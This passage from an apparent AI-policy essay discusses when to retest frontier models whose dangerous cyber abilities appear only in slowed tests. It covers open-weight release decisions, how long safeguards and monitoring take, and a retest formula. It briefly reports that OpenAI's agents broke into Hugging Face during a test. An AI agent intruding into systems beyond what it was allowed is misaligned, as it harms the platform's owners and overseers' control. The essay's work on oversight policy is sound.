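The cost of such errors depends on what the rule requires. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. Suppose ten abilities work only in slowed tests, and five of them later work live. If the rule treats all ten as present, the developer pays for safeguards against all of them, including the five that never work live. If the rule treats the test results as an early warning, the developer pays for ten retests, some preparation, and full safeguards against only the five that do.

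Regulating only live abilities avoids these false alarms but risks false reassurance, because a live test can miss an existing ability if it leaves out tools an attacker would have. Astra solved more than three times as many live games when it could run code.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The case for waiting is much weaker when a developer plans to release a model's weights, because after release it can no longer control the model's speed or monitor its use. Scheduled retesting would only reveal that the released model had become dangerous.

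For open weights, the developer therefore has to decide before the release, based on the speeds the model could reach while people still use it. In the test case, the question is whether anyone could soon make the whole loop between 4 and 16 times faster. A company that rents out wafer-sized chips might do so within weeks. OpenAI already adjusts its tests to the kind of access it expects people to have. For example, if it plans to release the weights, it tests what fine-tuning could add. It could test faster serving in the same way.

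Success in a paused test is not always a reason to keep a model's weights private. If the model would have to run 1,000 times faster to succeed in real time, the danger may be too remote to outweigh the benefits of releasing it. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company accept weaker protection of a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks. But the developer should include a margin for hardware that doesn't exist yet, because it can't take the weights back once they are released.

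### How long safeguards take

OpenAI's experience with Astra gives some idea of the time needed. OpenAI tightened its security after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. On 7 August, it concluded that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It paused one kind of training for two weeks, and on 18 August many of Astra's internal workloads were still waiting for stricter protection. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model three days later.

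OpenAI therefore needed at least several weeks, even though it already had monitoring and security teams. That is about the same as the five weeks between the release of Sol and its Ultrafast tier. If a provider first tests the faster tier shortly before launch and finds a problem, it may have to postpone the launch by a month or more. The delay is safe if the provider is willing to wait and no competitor offers the same ability first.

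People outside the company may need longer to prepare. A hospital that tests every software update on old equipment can't rebuild its network in five weeks, and a government may take years to set up a programme such as Britain's Cyber Shield. An early warning helps them most, but only if the developer or a body such as AISI shares the slow model's result with them.

### When to test again

A developer could set the speed for a retest from the time its safeguards take. If *S* is the required speed-up, *g* the yearly growth in speed and *L* the preparation time in years, then:

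retest when the whole loop is *S* ÷ *g*ᴸ times faster

In the test case, *S* is at most 16. If safeguards take six months and the loop gets 3 times faster each year, the developer should retest when the loop is about 9 times faster. If the loop gets 10 times faster each year, the developer should retest when it is about 5 times faster. Under the more cautious limit of 5, the new tier would require a retest if it makes the loop 8.5 times faster, but not if it makes the loop only 3.9 times faster.

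But speed grows in jumps, and a single launch can pass the limit, so a provider should measure the loop on a new tier before selling access. A fixed retest date is a useful backstop, because outsiders can also make a model more effective by writing better software around it. If speed grows 10-fold a year, the loop becomes 16 times faster after about 14 months. Subtracting six months for preparation puts the retest at about eight months, four months before the faster tier in the test case.

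The retest takes less time than the original test. Twenty one-hour attacks take 320 hours when the simulation runs 16 times slower, but 20 hours on the new tier at normal speed. The simulated defenders should include the provider's own monitoring, with its real delays.

Such a rule could fit into existing documents. When OpenAI accepts a model's risk under its Frontier Governance Framework, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons may no longer hold, and it could include a specific loop speed among them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists testing after deployment among the practices that company policies share, so developers would not have to accept a new principle. They would, however, have to run the slowed test to find out what speed to record.
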